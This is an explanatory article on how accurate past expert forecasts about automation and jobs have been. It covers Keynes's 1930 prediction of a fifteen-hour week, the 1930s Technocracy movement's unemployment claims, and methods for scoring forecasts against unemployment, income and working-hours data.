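# The accuracy of expert forecasts in past automation scares

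## What automation forecasts claim and how they can be scored

Automation forecasts are predictions about what machines will be able to do, how widely employers will use them, and how that will affect jobs. In the United States they drew unusual public attention in three periods: the 1930s, 1949 to 1966, and 2013 to 2017. In each period, many experts expected machines to soon do much of the work people did, and some expected mass unemployment. Others predicted that employment would hold up or that machines would never be able to do certain jobs, and these forecasts could also be wrong.

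The British economist John Maynard Keynes gave the best-known definition of the central fear, technological unemployment, in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He wrote that it arises when ways of saving labour are "outrunning the pace at which we can find new uses for labour". This definition concerns the whole economy, whereas displacement means that machines take over particular jobs or tasks, whatever happens to total employment.

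A forecaster can be right that machines will destroy an occupation and wrong that they will cause mass unemployment. Factories quickly wiped out the trade of Britain's handloom weavers after 1815, and the incomes of most domestic workers fell. Yet *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (Mokyr, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2015) finds no evidence of large-scale technological unemployment in those years. The weavers' children could work in the mills, or become engineers and telegraph operators. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) presents a framework in which automation displaces labour from old tasks, while new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines draw labour back in. The absence of mass unemployment was little help to the weavers themselves. Mokyr and colleagues note that, by many estimates, wages took longer than an average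 working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

### Three periods of alarm

Americans were already worried about machines taking jobs before the Depression. In Portside's *The Future of Work, a History*, Kevin Baker cites a *New York Times* headline from February 1928, "March of the Machine Makes Idle Hands", published when unemployment was little more than 4 percent. This worry spread after the crash of 1929. Technocracy, a movement that wanted to replace prices with units of energy, briefly gained followers in 1932 and 1933 by arguing that rising productivity must mean permanent unemployment.

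The postwar alarm began in 1949, when the Ford Motor Company moved its engine-block production to a largely automated plant in Ohio and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that such plants would cause disastrous unemployment. In 1964 a group of academics and activists, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, sent President Lyndon Johnson an open letter with a similar warning. The alarm of the 2010s followed the financial crisis and centred on robots, self-driving vehicles and software that could learn from data.

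The 1930s unemployment rates below come from Lebergott's *Annual Estimates of Unemployment in the United States, 1900-1954* (1957). The rates for later periods come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the official US source.

| Period | Start | Worst year | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930s | 8.9% (1930) | 24.9% (1933) | 14.6% (1940) |
| 1949–1966 | 5.9% (1949) | 6.8% (1958) | 3.8% (1966) |
| 2013–2017 | 7.4% (2013) | 7.4% (2013) | 4.4% (2017) |

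Unemployment was lower at the end of both later periods than at the start, and the number of people in work rose from 57.7 million to 72.9 million between 1949 and 1966 and from 143.9 million to 153.3 million between 2013 and 2017. At the end of the 1930s, the unemployment rate was still far above its 1929 level of 3.2 percent. It fell to 1.2 percent only in 1944, during World War II.

These figures are weaker evidence against the alarmists than they look. Mokyr and colleagues point out that worry about technology has often appeared when growth was slowing. High unemployment tends to fall once the economy recovers, with or without new machines, so it was easy to predict correctly in 1933, 1961 or 2013 that it would fall.

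The level of unemployment in the 1930s is disputed. The standard series counts people on federal emergency work programmes as unemployed. *Three-and-a-Half Million U.S. Employees Have Been Mislaid* (Darby, 1975) counts them as employed, which lowers the rate for 1934 to 1941 by 4 to 7 percentage points and would put the 1940 rate between 8 and 11 percent. Which series is better depends on the question. The standard series seems the fairer test of the theory of technological unemployment, which predicts a failure to find new uses for labour. Relief workers had jobs and wages, but private industry had not found a use for their labour.

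The unemployment rate also leaves out people who stop looking for work. Lebergott observed in the 1950s that many women who lost jobs left the labour force, so they were not counted as unemployed. Between 2013 and 2017, the share of American adults in the labour force fell from 63.2 to 62.9 percent while unemployment fell by three points. The share of adults with a job rose from 58.6 to 60.1 percent, so employment did recover, but by less than one would conclude from the unemployment rate alone.

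### Capability, adoption and employment

A claim such as "machines will replace bank clerks within twenty years" combines several predictions. A capability forecast concerns what machines will be able to do by some date. An adoption forecast concerns how widely people will use a working technology by some date. An employment forecast concerns the number of jobs, hours or unemployed people. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) describe economic predictions about AI as unavoidably "joint forecasts" of capability and adoption, and they designed a survey to separate the two. They gave economists, AI company staff, policy researchers and practised forecasters three written scenarios for what AI could do by 2030. The respondents assigned a probability to each scenario and then forecast growth and employment within it. Most of the experts' disagreement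 about the long-run economy came from different views of what very capable AI would do to it, and less came from different views of how fast AI would improve.

Cash machines show how a forecast can be right at one step and wrong at the next. According to Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, the machines worked well enough for general use by the mid-1970s, and a transaction cost the bank 27 cents by machine and $1.07 by teller. The United States went from about 31 machines per million people in 1975 to 1,135 in 2000, and the number of tellers in an average branch fell from 21 to about 13. A forecaster who predicted all of this in 1975 would have had an excellent record up to that point and would probably have gone on to predict a collapse in teller jobs, but total teller employment rose.

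The usual explanation, which Oks takes from the economist David Autor, is that cheaper branches led banks to open more of them. Between 1988 and 2004, tellers per branch fell by more than a third while the number of urban branches rose by more than 40 percent. These changes roughly cancel out, since it takes a rise of half to offset a fall of a third. They are therefore a better explanation of why teller jobs survived than of why their total number grew.

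The country's total number of full-time tellers then fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. Oks attributes most of the decline to banking by smartphone, which removed the reason to visit a branch. Branches per head peaked in 2009, which fits this explanation, but timing alone cannot separate the effect of smartphones from other causes. A prediction that machines would shrink the occupation was wrong if scored in 2005 and looks right, though very late, if scored in 2022. Whether it deserves credit depends on its wording, because a forecast that computers would cut the number of tellers eventually came true, while one that named cash machines did not.

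### Why a forecast of job losses needs a forecast of demand

The teller forecast left out a calculation. Employment in an occupation equals its output multiplied by the labour each unit requires. Suppose an occupation has 100,000 workers and a new machine halves the labour needed per unit. If output stays the same, employment falls to 50,000. If output grows by half, employment falls to 75,000. If output doubles, employment stays at 100,000, and any further growth adds workers. The same machine, with the same effect on each task, could therefore lead to any of these results.

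Automation may increase output by lowering prices. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, writes employment as L = D(p)/A, where A is output per worker and D(p) is the quantity that customers buy at price p. Under competition, and with labour as the only cost, the price is the wage divided by A, so doubling output per worker halves the price. The effect on employment depends on the price elasticity of demand, the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1 percent. As productivity rises, employment grows if the elasticity is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. In the example above, jobs hold steady at an elasticity of 1, and the loss of 25,000 jobs corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6.

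Real prices fall by less than this simple version implies because labour is only one of several costs. If wages make up half the cost of the product, halving the labour lowers the price by only a quarter, even if the machine is free. Output then doubles only if the elasticity is about 2.4. Rising incomes can also increase demand, which makes forecasting harder still.

The elasticity of demand also changes over time. Labour productivity in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold in the nineteenth century, but employment grew because consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold. People who had owned very few clothes bought more, and then bought curtains. Once most of those wants were met, lower prices led to few new purchases, and further productivity gains reduced employment. The number of production workers fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011 in broadwoven textiles,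 and from over 500,000 to 100,000 in steel. Bessen attributes some of the loss to trade, especially since the mid-1990s, and most of it to technology and changing demand. An observer in 1900 who concluded from a century of evidence that machines create textile jobs would not have foreseen the later decline.

All this concerns a single occupation or industry. Weavers or steelworkers who lose their jobs may find others, so even a correct forecast of demand for cloth or steel can establish only whether workers will be displaced, not whether they will stay unemployed.

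### Scoring a forecast

A fair score starts from the record: who made the forecast, what exactly they claimed, the horizon (the time between the forecast and the date it was made for), and the measure that can settle it. The verdict comes last, and five verdicts cover the cases:

- right: the outcome matched the claim by the stated date;
- right but late: the outcome came, after the date;
- too high: the quantity forecast exceeded the quantity observed;
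- too low: it fell short;
- impossible to score: no available evidence could settle the claim as worded.

"Too high" and "too low" apply to whatever quantity the forecaster named. Mokyr and colleagues cite a union leader whom Jeremy Rifkin quoted with approval in his 1995 book *The End of Work*. The union leader expected that within thirty years as little as 2 percent of the world's labour force would be needed to produce all necessary goods. The date has passed, and farms and factories still employ many times that share. The forecast of workers needed was therefore too low, which means the job loss it implied was too high. A defender could still argue over the word "needed", since a firm may employ people whom it could in principle replace.

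Many forecasts are much vaguer. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, tried to measure the accuracy of predictions made ten or more years ahead and concluded that little could be learned from the old ones. A 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 can be checked, but a 1964 forecast that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines" is almost impossible to check, because nobody can say how many services count as many, or whether a chess program has a high IQ. Precise forecasts can also be hard to check when the right data are missing. A 1967 forecast predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but sources for the actual number disagreed, and one of them started at age 15.

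Forecasts with vague dates are also hard to score. A claim that machines will "eventually" or "soon" replace some group of workers can never be proved wrong, because its author can always answer that the time has not come.

Conditions can also excuse a failed forecast. Keynes made a hundred-year forecast on the assumption of "no important wars and no important increase in population", so on a strict reading the Second World War released him from it. Warnings often have an unstated condition too, that nobody acts on them. The Triple Revolution committee asked for public works, housing and a guaranteed income, and according to Baker, Johnson's programmes included much of that list, though not the income. The absence of mass unemployment counts against the committee if machines were never going to cause it, but less so if public spending helped to prevent it. The sensible course is to score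 the prediction as worded and note the condition beside it.

"At risk" is the vaguest wording used in these forecasts. Frey and Osborne's estimate that 47 percent of US jobs were at risk, the most famous automation forecast of the 2010s, depends on it. An exposure score rates how far a technology could do an occupation's tasks, but it does not measure adoption or demand.

Muehlhauser adds two problems that clear wording alone does not solve. Past forecasters seldom stated their confidence, and being right half the time shows good calibration in someone who claimed 50 percent certainty but overconfidence in someone who claimed 90 percent. They also seldom gave a baseline, such as a simple continuation of the trend, so it is hard to judge whether a correct forecast took any skill. Some recent work does better. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collects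 monthly forecasts from 339 experts, whose median forecast is that AI will assist in 18 percent of US work hours by 2030. This adoption forecast can be scored in 2031 because it specifies a number, a place and a date.

### Which forecasts people remember

Muehlhauser found that people who argue about forecasting mostly trade anecdotes, with believers listing predictions that now look prescient and sceptics listing famous failures. Both kinds of list exist for automation. Pessimists Archive, a project on past fears of technology, catalogues alarms about machines and jobs by decade from the 1920s. Fortune (2026) lists word processors, spreadsheets and online shopping as technologies that did not destroy the jobs around them, but concedes that the bank tellers' story "cuts both ways". The tellers' story has also come to be told without naming the forecasters. In the interview that Oks quotes,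 Vice President J. D. Vance recalled "very stark predictions" from the 1970s, but did not say who made them or when the tellers were supposed to disappear.

Alarms that came to nothing make good stories, as do experts who confidently said that a machine would never do something it now does. Few people go back to look for dull forecasts that proved roughly correct, so any overall verdict drawn from remembered cases will give too much weight to the failures.

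One remedy is to choose the forecasters before looking at their results. Dan Luu took names from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists. Karnofsky (2022), in *The track record of futurists seems fine*, commissioned a review of predictions by Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, reasoning that they were not famous simply for having been right. Both methods are better than picking anecdotes, but they still sample only famous people, and a futurist whose predictions all failed unnoticed may never have become famous. Official projections are less prone to this bias because a statistical agency that publishes figures for many occupations at once records its unremarkable successes in the same table as its failures.

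## Keynes's 1930 forecast of a fifteen-hour working week

Keynes wrote *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* to answer people who thought the slump had ended economic progress. The essay began as an after-dinner talk for schoolboys and later became a public lecture (Crafts, 2021, *The 15-Hour Week*). Readers now remember it mainly for the fifteen-hour week, but Keynes also made claims about unemployment and income, and he was much more definite about some of these topics than others.

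### What Keynes claimed

Keynes called technological unemployment "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" but did not say when it would end, so the claim cannot be scored as worded. If the hundred-year horizon in the rest of the essay also applies here, the low American unemployment of 1966 and 2017 supports the claim. Keynes did not attribute all the unemployment of 1930 to machines, since he also blamed the banking system for keeping interest rates too high.

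Keynes was most definite about income. He wrote that he "would predict" living standards in "progressive countries" four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He based this on the growth of capital, which at 2 percent a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century, and of technical efficiency, which he put at more than 1 percent a year even in Europe. He added that farming, mining and manufacturing might need only a quarter of the usual human effort "in our own lifetimes".

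Keynes expected people to want some work in order to feel content, and to share out whatever work remained. He wrote that three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week "may put off the problem for ...", the problem being what to do with so much leisure. He gave no separate date for this, but it follows from his supposition, made "for the sake of argument", that people will be eight times better off in a hundred years. Most later writers treat the fifteen-hour week as a forecast for 2030, which is a fair reading but more definite than the text.

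Keynes attached his conditions about war and population to a broader statement that humanity might solve "the economic problem", the struggle for subsistence, within a century. The pace would depend on population control, the avoidance of war and civil conflict, a willingness to leave scientific matters to science, and the rate of saving. The Second World War broke the condition about war, and the American population grew from 123 million in 1930 to 340 million in 2024. These breaches do little to excuse his error on working hours, because wars and population growth would have delayed the age of leisure mainly by holding down income per head, which rose about as much as he predicted anyway.

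### Income per head

Growth at an annual rate g multiplies income by (1 + g)^100 over a century. The multiple is 4 at 1.4 percent a year and 8 at 2.1 percent, so Keynes's wide range of four to eight covers growth rates that differ by only 0.7 percentage points.

The U.S. multiples below are based on real output per person, calculated by dividing the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Real Gross Domestic Product* series by its *Population* series. For Britain, Crafts gives an index of real output per person that rises from 100 in 1931 to 515 in 2011, and the World Bank's *Constant GDP per capita for the United Kingdom* extends it to 2024.

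| Country and starting year | Multiple by 2024 | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| United States, from 1929 | 7.0 | 2.1% |
| United States, from 1930 | 7.7 | 2.2% |
| Britain, from 1931 | 5.8 | 1.9% |

The starting year matters because American output per head fell by almost a tenth between 1929 and 1930. Output per head grew by 1.8 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the agency's *Real gross domestic product per capita* series. If that pace continues, Americans in 2030 will produce about 7.8 times as much per head as in 1929, or 8.6 times as much as in 1930, so the forecast would be either right or slightly too low for the United States. British output per head has grown by only about 0.4 percent a year since 2007, but even with no further growth Britain would be well inside the forecast range in 2030.

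This was a better forecast than the British trend alone would have produced. In the Bank of England's *Labor Productivity* series, output per worker grew by about 0.9 percent a year from 1856 to 1930. At that rate it would have multiplied by about 2.4 in a century, but by 2016 it had already multiplied by 4.5. Output per worker is not the same as income per head, but the comparison suggests that Keynes did more than extend the past trend.

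Keynes's forecast looks less accurate for the typical American family. Friedman (2015), in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance*, points out that Keynes never defined "the standard of life". Median family income grew between 1947 and 2012 at a rate that would multiply it by just over 3.5 in a hundred years. By that measure, Keynes's range was too high. Friedman also notes that replacing worn-out capital and paying for defence took about ten percent more of American output in 2013 than in 1929, and households cannot consume that part. The difference is smaller in Britain, where consumption per person in 2011 was still 4.7 times its 1931 level by Crafts's figures.

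### Hours by the week, the year and the lifetime

Keynes's forecast was much bolder than the earlier trend in working hours, though Friedman considers the two roughly consistent. The American full-time week fell from 69 hours in 1830 to 47 in 1930. Another fall of 22 hours would have led to a 25-hour week, and another fall of the same proportion to a 32-hour week. The decline continued at nearly the same pace until 1970, when the average was just under 39 hours. It then stopped, and the average was 38.5 hours in both 1980 and 2012.

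Annual hours also reflect holidays, sickness and part-time work. Crafts estimates that British men worked 2,500 hours a year in 1931 and 1,840 in 2011. A fifteen-hour week would come to 780 hours a year. By 2011, about four-fifths of the way through the period of Keynes's hundred-year forecast, hours had fallen by less than two-fifths of the amount needed to reach that figure. If they kept falling by the same percentage each year, British men would reach a fifteen-hour week in the 2230s.

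To estimate lifetime hours of paid work, Crafts multiplies annual hours by the number of years a 20-year-old man could expect to live before retiring. That number hardly changed, from 42.4 in 1931 to 43.0 in 2011, so expected lifetime hours fell by a quarter, as annual hours did. But expected retirement grew from 4.7 years to 16.4, mostly because men lived longer.

| Measure | Around 1930 | Latest | Change | If Keynes had been right |
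|---|---|---|---|---|
| US working week (Friedman) | 47 hours | 38.5 hours (2012) | −18% | 15 hours |
| British men's working year (Crafts) | 2,500 hours | 1,840 hours (2011) | −26% | 780 hours |
| British men's paid work after age 20 (Crafts) | 106,100 hours | 79,175 hours (2011) | −25% | 35,233 hours |
| Share of waking life after 20 in paid work (Crafts) | 38.5% | 22.8% (2011) | −41% | 12.0% |

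The lifetime figures in the last column are Crafts's reconstruction of what Keynes might have predicted, assuming a fifteen-hour week, retirement at 65 and the lifespans that demographers expected in the 1930s. On these assumptions, a young man's lifetime hours outside paid work would have risen by 53 percent. They actually rose by 58 percent, and Crafts concludes that the outcome exceeded anything Keynes might have predicted.

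That conclusion gives Keynes too much credit. Men gained the extra free hours mainly by living longer, which the essay did not predict. They still did more than twice as much paid work as a fifteen-hour week would have required. Part of the gain went into housework and childcare. Leisure alone rose by about 42 percent, compared with the roughly 56 percent Crafts would have expected based on Keynes's forecast.

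Education further complicates the comparison because Crafts's calculation starts at age 20. In a June 2026 article, the Swiss think tank Avenir Suisse counted study as well as retirement. It estimated that a university student today will average about 20 hours of paid work a week over a lifetime, compared with more than 40 for a young man in 1930. This is the measure most favourable to Keynes, but it compares a student who starts full-time work after 25 with a man who started at 16, and many people today do not go to university. It also treats study as time free from work, whereas Ramey and Francis (2009), in *A Century of Work and Leisure*, count schooling as an obligation. They found that Americans aged 14 to 24 worked far fewer hours in 2005 than in 1900 but spent almost all the time saved in school.

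The British and Swiss figures all cover only men. In American figures that Crafts cites, which include women, men aged 25 to 54 averaged 44.7 hours of paid work a week in 1930 and 40.1 in 1970, while women of the same ages went from 10.1 hours to 15.7. An average man and an average woman together did 54.8 hours in 1930 and 55.8 in 1970, even though the working week was shrinking roughly on schedule in those decades. People did share out paid work, as Keynes hoped, but much of the sharing was between men and women.

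Ramey and Francis found the same over a longer period. Weekly hours per American worker fell by almost sixteen between 1900 and 2005, but weekly hours per person of working age fell by only five or six, and people aged 25 to 54 worked as much in 2005 as in 1900. Average leisure rose by four or five hours a week. Keynes's figure was too low on every measure of paid work, though by much less when work is measured over a man's whole life than by his working week.

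### Why hours fell so little

A rise in hourly pay affects working time in two opposite ways. People can afford more leisure (the income effect), but each hour off costs them more in lost earnings (the substitution effect). Ramey and Francis note that Keynes assumed the income effect would be stronger. Economists have offered several reasons why it was not strong enough to shorten the working week to fifteen hours.

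The most familiar explanation for why working hours did not fall as far as Keynes forecast is that people acquired new wants. Keynes thought that people would satisfy their absolute needs, which they feel regardless of what their neighbours have, and then turn to other things. But the list of needs grew. Nearly half of American households had a telephone in 1930, and doing without one later meant being cut off from ordinary communication. Residents of cities built around the car came to need one. Friedman calls these network effects and thinks they mattered, but is more sceptical that the wider choice of goods explains the long hours. Choice would have had to start growing faster in the 1970s to explain why the American working week stopped shrinking then, and Friedman knows of nobody who has shown that it did.

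Keynes himself saw that relative status was a difficulty for his forecast. He wrote that needs satisfied only by being ahead of others "may indeed be insatiable", but based his forecast on absolute needs. If people work to keep up with their neighbours, a general rise in income leaves them all with the same reason to work. This argument is plausible, but neither Friedman nor Crafts measures how many hours of work a week are due to competition for status. People also cared about status between 1830 and 1970, when the working week was getting shorter.

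Friedman attributes the end of the decline in working hours mainly to unequal income gains. American median family income grew by 2.8 percent a year from 1947 to 1973, but by only 0.3 percent a year from 1973 to 2012. The average hourly wage of nonsupervisory workers, in 2013 dollars, nearly doubled to $21.23 by 1973, then slipped to $20.13 by 2013. The working week stopped shrinking at about the time that growth in typical incomes slowed, and no other explanation fits the American timing as well.

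Even so, the theory can explain only about half of the miss. Before 1970 the week was shrinking by about two hours a decade, and at that pace it would have reached 27 hours in 2030, not 15. British hours fit the theory less well. Friedman says inequality widened in practically all the rich countries, yet British men's annual hours fell by just under 0.4 percent a year both before and after 1981. The theory also implies that people whose incomes rose most should have cut their hours most. But in the time diaries Crafts uses, paid work by highly educated British men rose from 320 to 332 minutes a day between 1974 and 2014, averaged over the whole week, while paid work by men with little education fell from 356 to 318.

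Those diaries fit better with the idea that work became more pleasant. In 1870 almost half of American workers were farmers or farm labourers, and fewer than one in twenty were professionals or managers. By the time Friedman wrote, farming employed about 1 percent and professional and managerial jobs more than a third. Ramey and Francis reproduce a 1985 survey in which Americans rated their enjoyment of various activities out of ten. Paid work scored 7.0, above housework at 5.8 and laundry at 4.8 but below television at 7.8 and reading at 8.3. People who enjoy their jobs almost as much as television have less reason to give up pay for shorter hours. Timing is again a problem for this explanation, because workers were leaving the farms long before the American week stopped shrinking.

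Institutions may also have kept hours long. Crafts gives the example of a man of 55 whose pension will be two-thirds of his final salary. If he works half-time for his last ten years, he loses five years' pay, and then a third of his full salary in every year of retirement. His total loss is 8.8 years' pay at 1931 life expectancy and 11.0 at 2011 life expectancy. Longer retirement thus gave such men more reason to keep working full-time. The example doesn't show how many men responded to this incentive. Friedman doubts that custom and institutions can explain much by themselves, because they had already allowed the week to fall from nearly 70 hours to under 40.

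These explanations are compatible. Unequal gains are the best-supported explanation for the United States after 1970. For the slow decline in British working hours, the evidence is better for pleasant work and the cost of a long retirement than for inequality, though nobody has measured how much each contributed.

### From income to leisure

Productivity gains used to shorten the working week could not also raise income, so Keynes's forecasts of growth and leisure were linked. The usual verdict, that he was right about growth and wrong about leisure, treats them as separate. Income per head depends on output per hour, hours per worker and the share of people who work. If that share stays the same and the week falls from 48 hours to 15, output per hour must rise about 13-fold for income to quadruple, and about 26-fold for it to rise eightfold. Hourly productivity would have to grow by 2.6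 to 3.3 percent a year for a century, a calculation Keynes did not make in the essay.

Productivity did not grow that fast. British output per worker rose about 4.6-fold between 1931 and 2011 while men's hours fell by a quarter, which implies that output per hour rose roughly sixfold, or 2.3 percent a year. At that hourly output, a man working fifteen hours a week in 2011 would have produced only about twice as much in a year as a man did in 1931. This estimate is rough, because the output figures cover all workers and the hours figures only men, and shorter days might have made each hour more productive, but the gap is large. Incomes rose as much as Keynes forecast partly because people kept working more than fifteen hours a week.

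A fifteen-hour week was possible by 2011, but only at a much lower standard of living than Keynes had forecast alongside it. Avenir Suisse argues that people could easily live at the standard of 1930 on fifteen hours of work a week, but that few would give up the washing machine, the car and the seaside holiday to do so.

To forecast working hours, Keynes had to predict both how much productivity would grow and how people would divide the gains between goods and free time. He had some evidence on the second question, since Americans had become much richer over the previous century and had shortened their working week by about a third. Extending that pattern would have given him a week of 25 to 32 hours, which is also too low so far but much closer to the 38.5 hours of 2012. Forecasters in the 1960s who expected a leisure society also assumed that people would use productivity gains to work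 much less.

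## American forecasts about machines and jobs in the 1930s

Keynes expected technological unemployment to pass, but two years later Howard Scott, leader of the Technocracy movement, told Americans that it would grow until the economy could no longer run on money and prices. The movement's clubs may have had a quarter of a million members in early 1933, according to American Heritage's *Howard Scott and His Technocratic Utopia*.

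### The Technocrats' figures

Scott, a self-described engineer whose credentials reporters soon questioned, ran an "Energy Survey of North America" from Columbia University with a staff of out-of-work architects and engineers. According to Time's *Science* column, they planned a chart for each of 3,000 commodities, showing the energy, workers and hours used to make it since 1830. They had finished about 150 charts when they began giving results to the press. They reported that a new machine made 540 light bulbs a minute and replaced 10,000 men. By their figures, the labour needed to build a car fell from 1,291 hours in 1904 to 92 in 1929, and the labour needed to make a ton of steel fell from 70 hours in 1900 to 13 in 1929.

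Some of these claims were careless. A second article in Time's *Science* column put the bulb machine's output at 442 a minute. The steel figures are also inconsistent. The Technocrats' totals for 1900, 600 million hours for 11 million tons, work out to 55 hours a ton, not 70. In *Technocracy*, a hostile essay, the socialist Temple (1944) recalls that Scott described a machine that could lay eight miles of road a day with two workers, but did not mention the roughly 35 trucks needed to supply it or the large gang of labourers who worked alongside it.

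The more serious problem is that hours per unit do not measure employment. The Technocrats' best examples of machines replacing workers came from steel and car making, where total labour had risen. Total hours in steel rose from 600 million to 770 million between 1900 and 1929 because output rose more than fivefold. American factories built about 22,000 cars in 1904 and about 4.5 million in 1929, so on the Technocrats' figures total labour in car making rose about fourteenfold.

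They also believed that American employment had peaked in 1918. They may have got that impression from factories, since the National Bureau of Economic Research (1938) found that manufacturing employed a growing share of the population only until 1919. But Lebergott estimated that civilian employment rose from about 38.5 million in 1918 to 47.6 million in 1929, so people were finding jobs outside manufacturing.

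### How many people would be out of work

Scott's most quoted line, from *Harper's* in January 1933, was that technology "has swept away the human worker". This was a false claim about the present rather than a forecast. The movement's forecasts were more varied.

In July 1933 Howard Scott told a convention of teachers that 15 million Americans were unemployed and that "at the present trend" it would not be long until there were 20 million, almost 40 percent of the labour force. The speech appears in Technocracy Inc.'s *The Words and Wisdom of Howard Scott*. The forecast was too high, although it was conditional on the trend continuing. Lebergott's estimate for 1933, the worst year of the Depression, is 12.8 million, and by February 1935 Scott was speaking of "over 12 million". The Technocrats' Magazine (1933), a popular publication about the movement, gave a higher figure of its own, warning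 that 30 million might be out of work that year, more than twice Lebergott's estimate.

The Technocrats made a much better forecast in 1932. They calculated that if factories returned to their 1929 level of production, half of the 12 to 14 million people then out of work would still be unemployed. This forecast can be tested against the figures below. The employment and unemployment figures come from Lebergott for the years up to 1940 and from the Bureau of Labor Statistics for 1948, and the output figures come from the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

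| Year | Real output (1929 = 100) | Civilians in work | Unemployed | Unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | 100 | 47.6 million | 1.6 million | 3.2% |
| 1933 | 74 | 38.8 million | 12.8 million | 24.9% |
| 1937 | 105 | 46.3 million | 7.7 million | 14.3% |
| 1940 | 120 | 47.5 million | 8.1 million | 14.6% |
| 1948 | 191 | 58.3 million | 2.3 million | 3.8% |

By 1937, production had returned to about its 1929 level. That year 7.7 million people were unemployed, or about 5 million if relief workers count as employed, as Darby prefers. The Technocrats' forecast of 6 to 7 million falls between these two figures, so it was about right.

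Machines were only part of the reason, because the labour force had also grown by almost 5 million since 1929. If output per worker had stayed at its 1929 level, producing the output of 1937 would have taken about 50 million people, and fewer than 4 million would have been unemployed. The Technocrats saw correctly that an economy which produced no more than it had in 1929 would have too few jobs, but they wrongly thought that it could not produce and sell much more.

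### Studies of re-employment

Economists had written about the question before Scott became famous. A reader's letter in Time's *Letters, Jan. 9, 1933* (1933) lists half a dozen of their earlier works and a digest of research that the Department of Labor had published in November 1932. The Works Progress Administration (WPA), the federal agency that gave jobs to the unemployed, ran the largest investigation later in the decade. The WPA's *National research project on reemployment opportunities and recent changes in industrial techniques* (1937) grew into a series of reports that ran until about 1940. Kaplan's *The Research Program of the National Research Project* (1937) lists papers on farming, mining, the railways, the Philadelphia labour market and the effect of a coal-loading machine in one West Virginia coalfield.

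The series opened with *Unemployment and increasing productivity* (Weintraub and Posner, 1937), a study prepared for that year's federal report on technology. According to a newspaper summary, *A Peek at Tomorrow's Inventions*, the report's contributors thought that unemployment in the next period of prosperity would depend "only in part" on new inventions. Even if industrial methods did not change, they wrote, the country would have to produce more than in 1929 to bring unemployment back to that year's level, because the working population was growing. The figures for 1940 show that this was right.

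Others observed the same gap between output and jobs. In *Technology and Livelihood*, a study for the Russell Sage Foundation, Van Kleeck (1944) reports that employment lagged behind production between 1933 and 1937 because many industries needed fewer workers for the same output. *Time* reported that the Federal Reserve's index of production stood at 120 in October 1939, just above its 1937 peak of 118, while employment was more than a million below its peak. The magazine attributed this largely to better machinery in industries such as steel and cars, though it warned that the index gave some industries too much weight.

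These studies established that machines displaced workers and that those workers did not quickly find other jobs, but they could not show that the shortage of jobs would last. Employers in the 1930s were installing better machines while customers had little money to spend, so a researcher who looked only at that decade could not see how the same machines would affect employment when demand was strong.

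### The economists' reply

Professional economists scorned Technocracy, according to the encyclopedia entry *Technocracy Movement*, which dates the movement's effective end to 1933. The Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published a rebuttal that year. In 1937, Technocracy Inc.'s *The Technocrat* still complained that economists quoted the rebuttal for reassurance.

In *Economic Aspects of Mechanical Progress*, Dankert (1933), an economist at Dartmouth College, took seriously the evidence that many displaced workers had not soon found new jobs, but called a permanent shortage of jobs "out of the question". Dankert argued that machinery had been improving for more than a century, so anyone who thought machines had now made work scarce had to explain why this had happened only in the previous few years. Dankert also saw no limit to human wants, and no reason to expect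 a lasting lack of jobs even if people satisfied all of them.

Dankert also attacked the popular idea that shorter hours would cure unemployment. Walter Teagle, the president of Standard Oil of New Jersey, had said that 40 percent of American workers would have been jobless in the boom of the late 1920s if the twelve-hour day of the 1880s had still applied. Dankert asked whether a sixteen-hour day would then have put 80 percent of them out of work. He argued that with longer hours people would have produced and consumed more, and about as many would have had jobs.

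Dankert was right on the main point and Scott was wrong, but Dankert's explanation of the slump has held up less well. He thought that wages and other rigid prices had adjusted too slowly to falling prices, and he considered the argument for maintaining purchasing power by maintaining wages "to a large degree fallacious". When the recovery eventually came, spending soared and wages rose.

Dankert was also confident that the working day would become much shorter. So were the Technocrats, who claimed that 660 hours of work a year, or less than thirteen a week, would be enough to make everything the country needed. Dankert gave no date, so his forecast cannot be scored, and the Technocrats were describing what was possible under their own system. Still, both the alarmists and their critic expected shorter hours, as Keynes did.

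### Was unemployment permanent?

War production ended the Depression. Average WPA employment fell from well over 3 million in the fiscal year 1939 to 271,000 in 1943, according to the agency's final report, WPA (1943). Roosevelt Institute (2020), a study of the wartime economy, finds that the resources for mobilisation came almost entirely from an unprecedented rise in employment and productivity, with almost no reduction in civilian spending. The Technocrats' theory implied that a surge in productivity would destroy jobs.

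The forecasters could fairly have objected to this test. The government was buying weapons on a scale that nobody expected to continue, and by 1945 about 12 million Americans were in uniform and so could not be counted as unemployed. Many people expected the relief to be brief. In 1939 Time wrote that a war boom might abolish unemployment "until peace brings the next depression", and van Kleeck recorded the same worry in 1944.

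By 1948 the armed forces had shrunk to fewer than 1.5 million people. Unemployment was 3.8 percent, and almost 11 million more civilians had jobs than in 1929. Output per worker had risen by about half since 1929, far more than it had between 1929 and 1937. Shorter hours explain part of the rise in employment, since the average factory week had fallen from about 44 hours to 40. But if everyone's hours fell in that proportion, Americans still worked about a tenth more hours in total than in 1929.

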